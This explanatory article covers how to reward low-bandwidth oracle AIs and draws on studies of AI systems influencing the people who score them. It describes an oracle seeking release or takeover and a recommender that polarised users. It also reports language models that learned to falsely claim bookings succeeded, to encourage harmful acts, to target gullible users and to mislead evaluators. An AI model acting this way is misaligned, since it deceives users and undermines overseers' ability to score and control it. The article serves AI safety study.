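# How to reward a question-answering AI that must choose from a short fixed list of answers

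## What is an AI restricted to a short list of answers, and what is it rewarded for?

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI confined to answering questions, with no other intended way to act on the world. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose each answer from a short fixed list that people wrote or checked beforehand. Bandwidth here means the amount of information a single answer can carry, measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two options, so an answer from a list of m options can carry log₂ m bits.

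Researchers proposed both restrictions for a system that is much more capable than its users and has goals that may not match theirs. A short list limits what such a system can say but gives it no reason to pick a good answer over a bad one. For that, the proposals rely on a reward, a number that the system receives some time after answering and that it chooses its answer to maximise. For many useful questions, no instrument can produce that number, so people have to supply it from their own judgement. The system then has a reason to influence those people, even though it can only choose from a short list. The main question about low-bandwidth oracles is which rewards avoid this problem, or at least contain it.

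### Why confinement alone fails

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case for oracles in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013). An AI without limbs or machinery cannot build a factory or break down a wall. There is also a political argument: people who disagree about almost everything could still agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas an AI that acts freely in the world needs somebody's values built into it. Armstrong concluded that oracles are safer than unconfined AIs, but that the box does not make them safe.

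The weakness is the one channel that has to stay open, the AI's communication with people. Armstrong's evidence was a set of role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and argued with a human gatekeeper, who stood to gain $10 by keeping him in. In three of five games the gatekeeper let him out. We can infer very little from five games with $10 at stake about how often this would happen with trained staff and real consequences. But the games show that argument alone can be enough, even from someone with only human abilities. Other routes don't require persuasion. An oracle could supply a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw, or the economy could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

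*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for the point that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI's goals conflict with those of its users. It also raises the question of why a highly capable system would not try to change its containment.

An oracle can affect the world without escaping, because people read its answers and act on them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this influence as the purpose of an oracle rather than a defect, since people consult one in order to be influenced by what they learn. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of the road to superhuman systems, classes a question-answering machine in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, with less control over its surroundings than other agents have. If that is right, people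 cannot remove an oracle's power to act and can only reduce the set of actions available to it, for example by giving it a list of permitted answers.

### What the list takes away

In 2013, Armstrong had already considered limiting an oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", each carrying about 1.6 bits. He expected a persuasion campaign to take considerably longer under this limit. It would still be possible, because each further question gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a hidden message. The oracle could also still steer people through the content of its answers.

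The clearest argument for restricting an AI to a list of answers comes from a model of how it might escape. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* traces the idea of keeping an AI safe by letting it only answer questions to Armstrong and O'Rorke, who published the model in 2017 and revised the paper in 2018. Their question-answering AI, called an oracle, has no motive except to maximise its reward. They make the pessimistic assumption that some possible output would lead the readers to release the oracle, and that once released it could collect far more reward than an honest answer could earn, for instance by taking over the machinery that delivers the reward. The oracle will therefore produce that output if it can find it, because doing so earns the most reward and not because it hates its users.

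A little arithmetic shows how strong this pull is. Let q(o) be the probability that output o leads to release, V the reward that a released oracle collects, and R(o) the reward for o as an ordinary answer. The expected reward is then

q(o) · V + (1 − q(o)) · R(o).

Suppose that the best honest answer earns 0.99 with no chance of release, that V is 100, and that a manipulative message is worthless as an answer, so R(o) = 0. The message has a higher expected reward than the honest answer once q(o) exceeds 0.99 per cent, so a text that works on one reader in a hundred is enough. A larger V lowers the threshold further. Warning the readers or choosing stubborn ones therefore helps little, because it lowers q(o) for each message but the oracle needs only one message above this very low threshold.

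Free text also allows too many messages for any team of reviewers to check in advance. A page of 2,000 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, can take about 10^2,863 forms. Reviewers can check a list of twenty options in an afternoon. If none of the twenty leads to release, q(o) is zero for each of them and the expected reward reduces to R(o), which is what people wanted the oracle to maximise. If there is some risk of release but it is the same for every option, the oracle still picks the option with the highest R(o), because the risk doesn't change how the options rank.

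The protection comes from the review, which the short list makes possible. A list of twenty paragraphs that the oracle wrote itself would offer far less protection. If even one option on the list leads to release, then under the model the oracle will choose it.

### From stock tips to a contest

Armstrong (2015) introduced the list for a different purpose in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*. He was looking for ways to use an AI designed to have almost no impact on the world, and he needed to know how likely each answer would have been without the AI. In his example, the AI chooses which of a thousand stocks will gain most in the coming year. A program that picks at random names any given stock with probability 1/1000, so the baseline is exact and the possible answers are known before the AI is switched on. He added that internet users could write the candidate answers for other kinds of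 question. Under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sketched an alternative and said one advantage was that it did not limit people to multiple-choice questions. That limit is a lasting drawback of using a list, because somebody has to think of the right answer before the oracle can choose it.

The next year, the list became an oracle design in its own right in a post called "Confirmed Selective Oracle". *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong's running index of his proposals, dates the post to 10 June 2016. The oracle is "selective" because it chooses from predetermined answers, and "confirmed" because people check the result afterwards. When the year is over, they look up where the chosen stock finished among the thousand and type in its rank. The oracle's only objective is to make that typed number small. For Armstrong, the attraction was that nobody has to define truth,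 accuracy or helpfulness for the oracle.

Armstrong acknowledged that an oracle could also satisfy the objective by getting control of whoever does the typing. His post therefore includes precautions: the oracle gets no back-channel and may ask no clarifying questions, and its operators observe it as little as possible and reset it completely between questions. The oracle must also allow for the effects of its own answer, since people will buy the stock it names and the tip may leak. An oracle that could have found the year's best stock if nobody acted on its answer may manage only one of the top ten once everybody reacts. Armstrong considered that loss acceptable as long as people avoid questions where the reaction would invalidate the answer.

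The names then changed several times. Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, a draft posted on 20 July, called the list design the "Verified Selective Agent" and described it alongside two others: a "Counterfactually Unread Agent", the precursor of the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an agent that works on a problem inside a virtual world for a limited time. According to the draft's abstract, the first two designs survive a slightly imperfect implementation, but the virtual-world design does not. Only the first two went into the 2017 paper. Armstrong's announcement of that paper, *Oracle paper*, presents the problem as one of cryptography, in which a user, Alice, wants an answer from her oracle without letting key information reach an eavesdropper, Eve. It describes the list design as "on-policy", meaning that the oracle earns its reward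 in ordinary use, when people read its answer and act on it. The 2018 revision dropped Alice and Eve from its abstract and used the name "low-bandwidth Oracle".

By 2019 the open problem was what to ask. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful: $350 for the best question to each of the two oracles and $300 for interesting near misses. After seeing the first entries, he also required entrants to say how long the oracle's task lasted and how people would calculate the result by the end of it. Many suggestions evidently had a question but no workable reward. In June 2020, *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reported that the low-bandwidth prize was split between Wei Dai, for a way to predict crime, and William_S, who proposed using the oracle to criticise plans.

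Commenters on the contest also found a gap in the escape model. Suppose the options are courses of action, and one of them would happen to stop some other dangerous AI that would give the oracle the maximum reward if it won. The oracle then has a reason to recommend a different course. Each option is harmless as text, so a reviewer checking the list for hidden messages will find none. The options differ in their effects once people carry them out, which are much harder to check.

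### How the reward completes the question

The stock example shows how much of a question sits in the reward. Let L be the answer list, |L| the number of options on it, and r(o) the final rank of the chosen stock, with 1 for the best. To turn the rank into a reward between 0 and 1, set

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

The AI earns a reward of 1 for picking the best of 1,000 stocks and 0 for picking the worst. Picking the stock that finishes tenth earns 990/999, or about 0.991, and a random pick earns one half on average.

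The question was which stock will rise the most, but an oracle with this reward names the stock with the highest expected rank. For example, a volatile stock might have a 60 per cent chance of finishing first and a 40 per cent chance of finishing last, while a stable one is certain to finish 300th. The volatile stock has an expected reward of 0.6 and the stable one has a reward of 700/999, about 0.70, so the oracle names the stable stock even though it has no chance of rising the most. If the reward were instead 1 for first place and 0 for everything else, the same oracle with the same beliefs would name the volatile stock. Under either rule, the reward depends only on the stock's rank, not on the size of the gains.

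The list of allowed answers also helps define the question. Removing the dull stock from the list changes the answer. Adding "buy nothing" means people must decide how to rank it before the oracle can compare it with the other options. The English sentence the user types helps the oracle only as a clue to which list and which reward apply.

### Twenty research teams

This is easier with stocks than it usually is, because every stock has a final rank whether or not anyone bought it. In an example from *Contest*, a funder must choose among a million AI safety projects, and a project without money produces no results to rank. Armstrong suggested letting the low-bandwidth oracle name a team A, picking a second team B at random, and rewarding the oracle if people judge after a year that A did better than B.

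On average, this comparison gives the same reward as the full ranking, for the price of two grants. If the judges have a settled order of merit for m teams, the team at rank r beats m − r of its m − 1 possible rivals, so its chance of beating a random rival is (m − r)/(m − 1), which is also the stock reward. An answer chosen from a million options, though, carries about 20 bits, and no committee will assess what might follow from funding each of a million projects.

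A smaller version is better for comparing reward schemes. A foundation has one grant, and 20 research teams want it. The answer list is the 20 team names, so m = 20 and an answer carries about 4.3 bits. The oracle names a team, and the foundation gives that team the grant. One year later, a panel of scorers reads what the team has produced and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which is the oracle's reward. An episode is one question, its answer and the time until the oracle receives its reward, here a year. The design assumes that the oracle maximises only the reward of its current episode.

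The set-up does well when measured against the escape model, because the oracle can only give one of 20 names, all of which the foundation knew before it asked. It cannot write the panel a letter or offer its members anything.

The foundation, however, wants good research, and the oracle's objective doesn't include research quality. In the stock case, people entered a rank that the market had fixed and anyone could look up, but here the number is the panel's own opinion. Suppose team 7 would do the best work of the 20 teams, but on a problem so technical that the panel would score it 0.6, while team 12 would do ordinary work and present it well enough to score 0.7. An oracle that foresees both scores would choose team 12.

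## Can an AI with only a few possible answers still manipulate the people who score it?

Yes, because the list restricts only what the oracle can write, while the reward depends on what people do and think after they read it. In the grant example, other people hear which team the oracle named, and the panel judges the work knowing that a powerful AI selected it. An oracle that foresees this names the team that will score highest after being named.

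That team may not be the best one, because announcing an answer can make it come true, a team can impress the panel more than its work deserves, or carrying out a decision can change who does the scoring. The oracle only picks the option with the highest expected reward, so "manipulation" here means that an answer's influence on people counts in its favour, whether or not there is any intent to deceive.

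### Answers that come true because the oracle gave them

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle whether a certain bank will still be open in a month. The oracle may answer only "yes" or "no", and it earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. With no announcement, the bank has a 95 per cent chance of staying open. If the regulator publishes a "yes", depositors relax and the chance rises to 99 per cent. If the regulator publishes a "no", depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99.5 per cent chance of closing. The expected reward is therefore 0.99 for "yes" and 0.995 for "no", so the oracle answers "no" and almost certainly causes a sound bank to close.

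This is a self-fulfilling answer, one that scores well because announcing it changed the outcome. The oracle chose it only because a collapse is slightly easier to predict than survival once the regulator publishes the answer. One bit was enough to cause the collapse, because bandwidth limits how many outcomes an oracle can choose between but not how much those outcomes differ.

Armstrong accepted part of this. In *Contest* he described the low-bandwidth oracle's answer as a "self-confirming prediction" and argued that the small number of options limits the harm. One of his sample entries asks which of his friends will surprise him most over the next fortnight, with Armstrong himself deciding afterwards whether the oracle was right. If the oracle names someone, he will presumably watch that friend more closely and find more to be surprised by. He notes that the AI has only about three bits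 to work with, enough to choose among eight names, and that none of his friends is particularly important to the world. Their unimportance probably explains more of the safety than the three bits do, since three bits would be enough to do serious harm if the list named eight banks instead.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the paper behind the escape model, consider questions like the one about the bank the worst that anyone can put to a low-bandwidth oracle. They recommend questions whose answer doesn't depend on whether people know it, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving". To define the term, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list L, which stands for the oracle producing no output. A reward R is top answer preserving if

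arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L.

The left side is the option that would have the highest expected reward if the oracle stayed silent. The right side is the option with the highest expected reward when the oracle announces it. If the two are the same, the announcement may still change the world, but it doesn't change which answer is best.

If a water company asks which of 20 weather stations will record the most rain next month, the question passes the test. Nothing that people do with the answer affects the rain, so the same station has the highest expected reward whether or not the oracle announces its answer. The question about the bank fails because "yes" has an expected reward of 0.95 and "no" has 0.05 when the oracle is silent, but "no" has the higher expected reward after an announcement.

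Between these cases, the form of the reward can determine whether the oracle favours the stock that would have won without its tip. Suppose that stock A would gain 10 per cent this year and stock B 8 per cent, that every other stock would gain less, and that the oracle's tip adds three percentage points to the gain of whichever stock it names. If the reward is the size of the gain, naming A earns 13 and naming B earns 11, so A remains the top answer. If the reward is the stock's final rank, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, both tips earn the maximum, because A finishes first if named and B, if named, beats A by 11 per cent to 10. The oracle then has no reason to prefer A.

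The definition is also hard to apply to the grant, because a team that nobody names receives no money and produces no work to score. Someone has to specify what the foundation does when the oracle gives no answer. For example, it could choose a team by lot, and the left side would then use the scores that the panel would give to teams chosen that way. Even then, the definition doesn't provide a way to check whether a question meets it. The people asking would need to know how everyone would have behaved without the answer, which they can't observe once they have published it.

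### Answers that impress the panel

This example uses three of the foundation's teams. A team's merit is the score its work would deserve after a year with the grant. The panel judges merit correctly, except that it scores a team higher when it knows the AI picked that team.

| Team | Merit | Added because the AI picked it | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
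| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The oracle names team C, the weakest of the three, so the foundation gets work worth 0.5 instead of 0.7. The numbers are invented, but the additions could plausibly be uneven. Team A might work in a field with settled standards, where the panel members trust their own judgement, while team C's work might be so speculative that an AI's endorsement is the best evidence the panel has.

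In general, if team i has merit qᵢ and the pick adds bᵢ, the oracle names the team with the largest qᵢ + bᵢ. Suppose that this is team k while the best team is j. Then qₖ + bₖ is at least qⱼ + bⱼ, and so

qⱼ − qₖ ≤ bₖ − bⱼ.

The foundation never loses more merit than the difference between the two additions. A panel that adds the same amount to every team the AI picks therefore does no damage, even if it adds a lot. If the panel didn't know which team the AI picked, every b would be zero. One entrant in *Contest* raised a version of this problem about experiments. The people who run them may be influenced by which one they think the oracle picked, and the oracle would take that into account when picking.

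The same table could also describe a good decision. Perhaps the AI's endorsement brings team C two excellent recruits and a better laboratory, and the team's work really is worth 0.8 by the end of the year. The foundation should then be glad that the oracle named team C, because the announcement improved the outcome. The reward is 0.8 whether the work got better or the panel got more generous, so an oracle that maximises the reward treats the two cases the same.

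A panel can also misjudge a team for reasons unrelated to the AI. In the earlier example, the panel preferred team 12's ordinary work to team 7's better but more technical work. If it would do so however the foundation chose its teams, team 12 has the highest score with or without an announcement. The question is then top answer preserving, but the oracle still names the wrong team. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition rules out answers that win because of the announcement, but it doesn't prevent errors the scorers would make anyway.

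A short list does help, because it limits the influence available to the oracle. Suppose one team in twenty is like team C, with an addition large enough to overturn the ranking. A list of three teams drawn at random then contains at least one such team about 14 per cent of the time, a list of 20 about 64 per cent of the time, and a list of a million almost always. An oracle that writes free text doesn't need such a team to be listed, because it can compose a case for whichever team would benefit most from one. An oracle with a list can only use an opportunity that the list happens to contain. But its incentive to use that opportunity is the same however long the list is. Even with two options, it still names the one with the higher score, whatever made that score higher.

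### Decisions that change who does the scoring

In *Contest*, Wei Dai proposed a use called "Consequentialist" that is more ambitious than having the oracle choose among teams or stocks, though the prize went to narrower ideas. People write a list of courses of action and ask the oracle which would have the best consequences. They carry out the action it picks and wait for some time. A group of judges then rates how good the consequences were, and that rating is the reward. Wei Dai noted that this more or less covers all his other entries for the low-bandwidth oracle. Searching for a software bug or evacuating a town, for example, is also a course of action.

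The action the oracle recommends can affect the judges who score it. Suppose the foundation's list contains policies instead of teams. One policy spreads the money over ten small groups, and the judges would rate the result 0.8. Another gives the whole programme to a single large institute, whose staff then take over most of the seats on the panel and rate the decision 0.95. So the oracle recommends the institute. Nobody has lied to the judges or flattered them, and a reviewer who read the list beforehand would have seen two respectable policies.

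A commenter called cousin_it raised the most extreme form of the objection, the case described earlier in which the oracle steers people away from an action that would stop a hostile AI. He called this a milder version of a problem he had found with oracles that give long answers, where a future hostile AI could write the message itself.

A calculation shows how much the objection depends on the size of the reward. Let p be the probability that the hostile AI wins if people don't stop it, and suppose that it then pays the oracle the maximum reward of 1. The judges would rate the action that stops it J₁ and the alternative J₂. The oracle prefers the alternative if

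p + (1 − p) · J₂ > J₁, that is, if p > (J₁ − J₂) / (1 − J₂).

With J₁ = 0.9 and J₂ = 0.6, p must exceed 75 per cent. If the alternative is nearly as good, with J₂ = 0.85, p need only exceed one third. In the escape model, a released oracle could collect a reward of 100, and using that figure in place of 1 lowers the first threshold from 75 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A hard ceiling on the reward therefore makes the problem much smaller, provided the ceiling still holds after a takeover. The objection also assumes that the hostile AI has some reason to reward the oracle, and cousin_it didn't give one. The example with the institute needs neither assumption, so it is more worrying in practice.

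Judges who wait five years before scoring an action know much more about its consequences than judges who wait five weeks. But the longer wait also gives the action more time to change who the judges are, what they believe and whom they answer to.

### Systems that choose from fixed items

None of this proves that a real learning system would find and use such influence. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems, which also choose from a set of items made by people and are often rewarded for human reactions such as clicks.

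Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender system with only three options: an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The system made 30 recommendations in a row to one user and received a reward of 1 for each click. Each of the five simulated users had fixed starting probabilities of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on left-wing articles 40 per cent of the time and on the other two kinds 10 per cent of the time. Drawing on social media research, Kasirzadeh and Evans also made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles after receiving one from the opposing side, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. The system could not observe these probabilities, only its past recommendations and the user's clicks.

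They trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action and is guaranteed to converge on the best policy in a problem this simple. With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying them. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's tastes didn't respond to the recommendations, and the system just recommended centrist articles to that user. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who weren't in the training set.

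The system gave up clicks early in the session to get more later. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing recommendations loses about 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 expected clicks. If those recommendations raise the user's probability of clicking to its ceiling of 0.75, the next fifteen left-wing recommendations bring in 15 × (0.75 − 0.4) = 5.25 more clicks than they otherwise would. In practice the gain was smaller. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best-performing source, got a similar total. Yet each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system learned the polarising strategy. They concluded that this kind of training tends to produce the unsafe policy, even though a similar reward was available without it.

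The result shows that limiting a recommender to a reviewed list of three harmless items offers no protection when the order in which it recommends them matters. Each recommendation carried about 1.6 bits, but the whole session carried about 48. The result is no evidence about how easily real people polarise, because the experimenters built the polarisation effect into the simulation. An oracle that gives one answer and then collects its reward has nothing to gain from polarising the user, because the extra clicks would come after its episode had ended.

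Kasirzadeh and Evans also asked whether known remedies would work. One is to model the user's tastes at the start and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts, so the system gains nothing by changing the user. The foundation could similarly score the work by the standards the panel held before the announcement. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A user who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes, and a panel that learned something from team 7's difficult research would have to score it as if it hadn't.

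Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested an even tighter restriction, with two options and a reward for the current step only. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, such as when a news service drives away the readers whose clicks it can't predict. In their test, the system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next step's reward. A system that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect. The researchers counted cooperation as a failure because it meant the system was giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

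Ordinary learning algorithms passed almost every time. But when the researchers added population-based training, the systems often learned to cooperate if the population was large. Population-based training runs many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. The reward was unchanged, but copies that had cooperated earlier were in better conditions at the time of selection, so selection favoured them. Plain Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without selection, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperated after having already cooperated, which led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

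The same researchers then simulated a news service that was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but the readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems with more than 60 per cent accuracy; below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. This hints that weak systems may look safe because they are not yet good enough to benefit from influencing people. The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two-option test but didn't work in the news simulation.

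### Language models that people reward for pleasing them

Unlike the oracle that the proposals assume, language models write free text, and companies actually train them on human approval. The studies here date from 2024 and 2025, and their models are much weaker than that oracle.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from users. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled those the simulated users especially liked or disliked, and retrained the model on them. They used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings. They chose settings where they expected manipulation or deception, so the results don't show how often it would occur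 elsewhere.

In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather in New York. In a second setting, people with a strong urge to do something harmful talked to the model as if to a therapist, and it learned to encourage them. In a third, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

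The remaining setting comes closest to the "Consequentialist" problem, because the advice changes the state of the person who gives the score. A simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks for advice, acts, and then continues the conversation. The simulated users enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, since most people wouldn't be so pleased with the results.

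They answered part of that concern with another experiment in the therapy setting. This time, the only users who rewarded harmful encouragement were those whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when the vulnerable users were only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users would hardly show this. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

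The obvious fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples during training reduced the behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could create false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the model reason in a hidden scratchpad, they found some strategic thinking but mostly justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. This fits the point made at the start that a system can learn to exploit its scorers without planning to deceive them.

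Experiments with simulated users don't show whether real evaluators would be fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment with human subjects. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its output. The experimenters knew the correct answers and measured how accurately people evaluated the model's work before and after this training. They used ordinary training methods and weren't trying to produce a deceptive model. On programming tasks, the evaluators rewarded programs that looked correct to them, and the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people usually check for.

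The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

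This case is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because several things changed at once and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, but it is better evidence about the scorers. Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision. The user test relied on the same kind of approval as the additional reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval.

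### Which of these effects would a list have removed?

Some of this behaviour requires the model to write its own answers. A model that chooses among 20 reviewed programs can't write one that exploits gaps in the evaluators' tests, or make its code harder to read. It can't drop the health warnings from its advice about smoking if they are part of the fixed text, and it can't invent a remark about the weather in New York. Much of what made the GPT-4o update unpleasant was its tone, which reviewers of a fixed list could set in advance. The list protects against these behaviours as long as the answers on it are sound. If one of the 20 programs contains an error that the tests don't catch, a reward for passing those tests gives the model no reason to avoid it. If the reward also favours speed, for example, and the faulty program is the fastest, the model will choose it.

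Other effects need very little output. The false claim about the booking takes one bit, because the model only has to choose "booked" over "not booked". Agreeing with someone's politics or telling a hesitant person to go ahead and smoke also takes one bit. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system polarised its users with three options, and Krueger and colleagues found the incentive with two. Both results needed a long series of choices, so allowing only one answer per reward guards against them in a way that a short list can't. It doesn't prevent the false claim about the booking, which needs only one answer.

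An AI with only a few possible answers can also still target particular people. The model in the therapy experiment singled out 2 per cent of its users by what it read about them, and it could still have read this if its answers had been restricted. If it had been able to reply only "do it" or "don't", it could still have given the first reply to gullible people and the second to everyone else. The foundation's oracle could likewise name one team for a cautious scoring panel and a different team for an adventurous one. Withholding the panel members' names might help, as long as the oracle can't guess them.

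A short list may make some exploits easier for a learning system to find. Williams and colleagues' model had to find its tactics through random variation in what it wrote, and it still needed only a few rounds. A system that repeatedly chooses from the same 20 options will soon have tried them all and learned which one its scorers overrate.

The booking lie worked because the user saw the model's claim but not the error. Similarly, the foundation's panel reads what the chosen team produced in a year but never sees what the other 19 would have done with the money.

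## How can people score an answer that has no checkable truth?

People can score such an answer by comparing it with another. On its own, a score of 0.7 for the chosen team's work means little, because the panel doesn't know what an ordinary team would have done with the same money. In the random comparison, people therefore also fund a team drawn at random, and the panel judges the oracle's choice against it. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the judgement to be entirely subjective, so nobody has to define good research.

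### Two grants instead of twenty

A panel's order of merit is stable if it doesn't depend on which teams the panel compares or which one the oracle named. With a stable order, naming the team at rank r of m has an expected reward of (m − r)/(m − 1), the same as if the panel ranked every team's work. With 20 teams, the one at rank 1 always wins and earns 1. The team at rank 5 beats 15 of its 19 possible rivals and earns 0.79 on average, and the team at rank 15 beats five of them and earns 0.26. Each place in the order is worth 1/19, or about 0.05. An oracle that maximises its expected reward therefore names the best team, even though the foundation has paid for only two teams' work.

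The saving makes the reward noisier, because a single comparison gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The noise doesn't affect an oracle that can already predict the panel's verdicts, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that knows a lot about its users and how they will react. But it would be a serious problem for a system that had to learn from its rewards. To tell the fifth-ranked team from the sixth with reasonable confidence, such a system would need roughly 500 comparisons for each team, and each comparison takes a year.

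The proposals also differ in what they pay for. In *Contest* the oracle earns its reward if its team wins, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke pay it according to how much better its team did. If team i would score sᵢ and all m scores add up to S, the expected margin over a random rival is

sᵢ − (S − sᵢ)/(m − 1) = (m · sᵢ − S)/(m − 1).

The expected margin rises with sᵢ, so an oracle rewarded by the margin names the team with the highest expected score. An oracle rewarded for winning names the team most likely to beat a random rival, which may be a different team.

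Either way, the comparison cancels whatever affects both teams equally, such as a lenient panel or a bad year for the whole field. It doesn't cancel anything that affects only the team the AI chose, such as the extra credit a panel gives that team because it knows the AI's choice.

### Criticising a plan

William_S's entry in *Contest*, which shared the prize for this kind of oracle, uses the random comparison to look for problems in a plan to build an aligned AI, meaning one that does what people want. People list lines of thought about the plan, such as open questions or ways it could fail. The oracle picks one, and people draw another at random. They think about both for a fixed period and reward the oracle if they judge its choice more useful to think about. A line of thought that exposes a fatal problem everyone had missed counts as very useful.

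This use of an oracle is attractive because the oracle only points people to where they should look. People do the reasoning themselves, and once they have found a fatal flaw they can often confirm it without trusting the AI. The weakness is that somebody must already have listed the line of thought that leads to the flaw. After the contest closed, John_Maxwell suggested loosening this requirement by having the oracle highlight lines in the plan, plus perhaps three paragraphs from a huge collection of papers and forum posts, that together come closest to pinpointing the problem. But choosing three paragraphs out of ten million conveys about 67 bits, which is a lot for a low-bandwidth oracle, and he didn't say how people would calculate the reward.

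William_S's reward also has its own flaw, because it does not reflect how useful the winning suggestion was. Suppose the list has 20 lines of thought. One has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a fatal problem, which would be worth 100, and is otherwise worthless. Another is certain to produce a small improvement worth 5. The other 18 are worth 1 each. The safe suggestion beats a random rival about 99 per cent of the time and the risky one only 20 per cent of the time, so the oracle proposes the small improvement. If people instead rewarded the oracle by how much more its suggestion was worth than the rival, the risky suggestion would earn 18.8 on average and the safe one 3. People should want the risky suggestion when a plan could end in disaster.

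The judges are the same people who did the thinking, and the entry includes no step to hide from them which suggestion came from the oracle. They may think harder about that suggestion and so find more in it, which would make the oracle's answer self-fulfilling. They may also assume that a powerful AI had a good reason for choosing it.

### How readily do evaluators defer to an AI?

The best evidence comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could catch the mistakes of a model that usually knew more than they did. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-answer questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation involving Lojban, an invented language.

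For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.

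GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were right on 74 per cent without the suggestions and 73 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. Even after doing research, they were about as accurate as someone who accepted every answer the model gave. Their confidence in the model's answer also rose after they had researched it, even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many explained that they had become surer because they had found nothing to contradict the model. The suggestions were probably too poor to help much. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

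In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered similar questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, but people using it were right only 69 per cent. Participants who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

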